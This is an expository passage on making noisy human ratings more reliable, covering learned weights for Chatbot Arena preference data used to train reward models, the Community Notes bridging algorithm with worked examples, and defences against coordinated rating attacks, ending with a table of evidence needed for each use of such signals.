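Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but it doesn't show which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so it can't clean a training set. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* instead gives each training pair a weight and learns the weights from a smaller set of trusted pairs. The method trains a reward model, measures its loss on the trusted pairs, and calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss. It then adjusts the weights and repeats.

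The researchers tried this on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena, with 6,796 trusted pairs about science, mathematics and coding. The trusted labels came from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness. On separate test pairs, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave every answer a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these subjects from the unweighted votes.

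Weighting also restored performance in almost all cases when the researchers mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. They also tested labels from a language model, which matched human votes only 68% of the time. Adding these labels to human data without weights made the reward model worse than using human data alone, but with weights the mixture did better than either source alone.

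In another experiment, the researchers chose weights to make the reward model rank AI models as Arena's voters did. The median rank correlation for models left out of this process rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The method helps predict a leaderboard, but it can't correct a bias that the voters share, because it is fitted to their votes. A team that wants correct answers needs trusted labels based on correctness instead.

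Keeping only the examples that look most useful is simpler, but it did worse. When the methods tested kept a small share of the data, the preferred answers in that share tended to be longer, which may have trained the reward model to rely on length.

### Requiring agreement across camps

A platform can also change how it combines votes. X, formerly Twitter, did this in Community Notes, where users write notes that correct or add context to posts and other users rate the notes. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the system replaced simple majority rule in February 2022 with an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

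The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use to predict ratings. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generously the user rates, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The algorithm uses only the ratings to place the user and the note on a single line, at positions f_u and f_n. If both are on the same side of zero, their product raises the predicted rating. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main conditions for publishing a note are that i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

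Suppose μ is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and the two camps have f_u = 1 and f_u = −1. Each of two notes gets 100 ratings:

| Note | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Simple average | f_n | i_n before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 ratings, average 0.95 | 20 ratings, average 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B | 50 ratings, average 0.75 | 50 ratings, average 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

A simple average ranks note A first because more of its supporters took part, but the algorithm attributes much of their approval to their viewpoint and so ranks note B higher.

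It also penalises notes with few ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, the penalty works roughly like adding nine neutral ratings, so note B, with 100 ratings, scores 0.45 × 100 / 109 ≈ 0.41, just enough for publication. With 50 ratings it would score 0.38, which is not yet enough. Only about 9% of notes are published, on average 26 hours after the post. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other condition in Laprevotte's reconstruction, about a third would also have reached the required score if they had received enough ratings like those they already had.

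Agreement across one divide doesn't guarantee agreement across others. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings in *Two Fault Lines* and found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided users politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a model with only one line of disagreement can't show that people at one end of the second line supported them.

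### Making cross-camp ratings harder to manipulate

A group can try to exploit the formula by coordinating its ratings. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports that X has other defences, including one that detects groups of accounts that rate together. Simulated attacks on the formula alone may therefore overstate the danger.

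Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving each user a weight, ρ_u:

rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n.

Users get a high weight if their ratings follow the estimated helpfulness of notes after the model adjusts for each user's generosity and viewpoint. Users who always support their own camp, rate at random or call everything helpful get a low weight. Most users keep about the same influence as before, but the 1% with the lowest weights keep less than half of theirs.

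They tested the change on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. To simulate coordinated attacks, they had groups of 10 to 80 users from one camp give the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the other. Measured by squared change, the attacks moved the notes' scores 8% to 39% less than under the existing formula, so many scores still moved considerably. In a separate test with uncoordinated bad raters, the weight distinguished an honest user from a bad one about 96% of the time.

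The new formula also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. Goyal and colleagues measured this accuracy by comparing each formula's early scores with its own later ones, so the result shows how quickly the scores settle, not whether they are right. To test whether they are right, they used artificial data. The new formula recovered the true quality of notes more accurately, but they had generated the data from the same kind of model. They also acknowledge that someone could rate honestly to build up influence and then use it against a few chosen notes.

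Outside researchers can't apply these methods to most upvotes, because Reddit and Stack Exchange don't publish who cast each vote. The platforms could, but the methods would reduce the effect of partisan voting without correcting mistakes that both camps make.

### How much evidence each use needs

No single rate of agreement makes a signal good enough for every purpose.

| Use | Evidence it requires |
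|---|---|
| Training a reward model | On a random sample, labels match blind expert judgments clearly more often than chance, and length, timing or author doesn't explain the match. After training, experts also check outputs from any model that the reward model helped to train. |
| Ranking models | The researcher has estimated the label error rate and checked that errors don't favour one model's style. The gap between models is larger than the combined uncertainty, and experts confirm the order on a random sample of the models' own outputs. |
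| Claiming human-level ability | People and the model do the same tasks under stated limits on time, attempts and tools. The report describes the people's skill and how the researcher selected their work, and blind judges or an independent outcome decide the result. |
| Claiming correctness | Tests, proofs or specialists check the answers themselves, and the researcher reports how often those checks make mistakes. Votes and acceptance can help choose which answers to check first. |
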